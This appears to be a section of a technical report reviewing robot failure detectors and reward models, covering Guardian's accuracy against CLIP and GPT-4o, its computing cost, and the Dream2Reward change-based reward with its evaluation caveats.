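Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so a model has few chances to learn what a missed grasp looks like. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) created examples of failure by altering successful attempts. In simulation, it made the gripper miss the object, stay open, take the wrong object or leave the right one in the wrong place. In recordings of real robots, it changed the instruction so that the video no longer matched, or replaced the final image with the first one.

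Guardian is a version of InternVL3-8B, a generative model, fine-tuned on about 31,000 examples, including faulty plans. It receives images from before and after an action, often from several cameras, and describes them before judging whether the action succeeded. Over four test sets, it accepted 91% of successful actions and rejected 76% of failed ones. The paper uses "false positive" for a success that the model flags as a failure. This report uses the term for a failure that the model accepts as a success, which gives a false-positive rate of 24%.

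| Type of failure | Detected |
|---|---|
| No progress | 96% |
| Gripper closed or pushed in slightly the wrong place | 89% |
| Gripper did not close | 86% |
| Wrong object | 85% |
| Right object in the wrong state or place | 61% |

A missed grasp is thus one of the easier failures for Guardian to detect, probably because the first image shows where the object started. If the object has not moved, the grasp has failed, and the model does not need to inspect the gap between the fingers. A misplaced object is harder to detect because it did move, and only its exact final position shows the error. In the example with 100 attempts and 10 successes, 48% of the accepted attempts would be real successes if every failure were a missed grasp, and 21% if every failure were a misplaced object.

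Pacaud and colleagues had a person check a sample of Guardian's written reasoning from three sets of real videos. Faulty descriptions of the images caused 68% to 93% of the misjudged cases. In one case, the description correctly had a pot moving to the right-hand burner but left out that the pot was above the burner instead of below it. Spatial relations therefore remain a weak point even for a scorer that doesn't use a single-vector score.

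This study seems to contain the only direct comparison with CLIP. Pacaud and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of CLIP with the same examples they used for their own model, then tested both on three sets of real videos.

| Test set | CLIP with trained classifier | GPT-4o | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail | 42% | 80% | 86% |
| UR5-Fail | 51% | 77% | 77% |
| RoboVQA | 52% | 79% | 85% |

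UR5-Fail has equal numbers of successes and failures, so CLIP's 51% there is no better than guessing. A classifier trained on CLIP's features can use information that captions can't pick out, so this result is stronger evidence against CLIP than a low similarity score would be. But such classifiers often fail on images unlike their training data. Guardian, the larger system, works better, but it differs from the CLIP classifier in size and architecture as well as in how it combines image features, so the comparison doesn't show that pooling is the reason. It also doesn't test CLIP's plain similarity score.

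The image encoders in Guardian and RoboJev stayed frozen during training. Both systems improved from training only the part that interprets the image features. This suggests that the features already contained much of the evidence about success, although neither system uses CLIP's encoder.

When Pacaud and colleagues let a simulated robot retry after Guardian reported a failure, average success over ten tasks rose from 45% to 54%. Success rose from 54% to 75% at opening a top drawer and from 6% to 20% at closing a bottom drawer. On a real arm in normal conditions, using the same base model without the failure training lowered success. For example, success at putting food in a box fell from 15 to 12 out of 20, but rose to 18 with Guardian.

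### The cost of a verdict

Guardian takes 4.3 seconds per judgement with written reasoning. Without it, Guardian takes 0.68 seconds but is slightly less accurate. RoboJev takes 0.26 seconds, and judging 1,000 attempts costs about $0.19 in computing. CLIP took about 50 minutes to score the 600,000 training steps in the earlier example. At one query per step, RoboJev would take 43 hours and Guardian with written reasoning would take 30 days.

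Gumbsch and colleagues avoid most of this computing time by querying the scorer only once, at the end of each attempt. If an attempt lasts 100 steps, the same run needs 6,000 queries, which would take 26 minutes with RoboJev and about 7 hours with Guardian. But this makes the reward sparse, a problem that similarity scores were meant to avoid. A delay of a few seconds is often acceptable for a robot that needs one verdict before it moves on.

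### Scoring the change instead of the progress

Many reward models estimate progress, meaning how far along a task a scene appears to be. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) argues that progress alone cannot distinguish a success from a failure that looks equally advanced. For example, a drawer that is sliding open and one that has jammed at the same point can look equally advanced. Any reward that depends only on progress must then give them the same value, because its input is the same. This proof applies only when the progress estimates are equal, so it does not show that every progress model fails on every near-miss.

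Their alternative is a relative of the delta features that Cui and colleagues used. A network trained only on successful demonstrations predicts how the image features should change over the next half-second. The reward compares this predicted change, *d̂*, with the actual one, *d*:

$$r=\cos(d,\hat d)\,\exp\!\left(-\left|\log\frac{\|d\|}{\|\hat d\|}\right|\right)$$

The cosine depends on the direction of the change, and the second factor depends on its size, which a plain comparison of delta features leaves out. If the drawer sticks and the features change in the right direction but by only a fifth of the expected amount, the reward is 0.2 instead of 1, before a further penalty for changes of the wrong size brings it slightly below zero. The method also avoids pooling, because it takes its features from a grid of 16 by 16 positions.

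On 400 real attempts, Dream2Reward ranked a success above a failure 95% of the time, or 80% without the instruction. Robometer did so 93% of the time, and Robo-Dopamine, another progress model, 41%. These figures are less impressive than they look because 200 of the 234 successes in Zhang and colleagues' set were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from a trained robot controller. A score that only distinguished human control from robot control would reach about 93% on this set.

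Training a robot on the reward is a better test, since no human demonstrations can inflate the result. Zhang and colleagues trained simulated arms from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave. The arms trained with Dream2Reward succeeded almost every time by the end of training, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine learned neither task. In the microwave task, the training stages that Robo-Dopamine scored highest had a true success rate of 0.5%, compared with 100% for the stages that Dream2Reward scored highest.

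Closing a drawer is a favourable case because the drawer stops by itself when shut. If the goal were to open a drawer to a certain point, one that moved correctly but stopped a centimetre short would earn nearly the same total as one that reached the goal, since only the last moments would differ. Zhang and colleagues did not test such early stops separately or run CLIP's score on any of their attempts.
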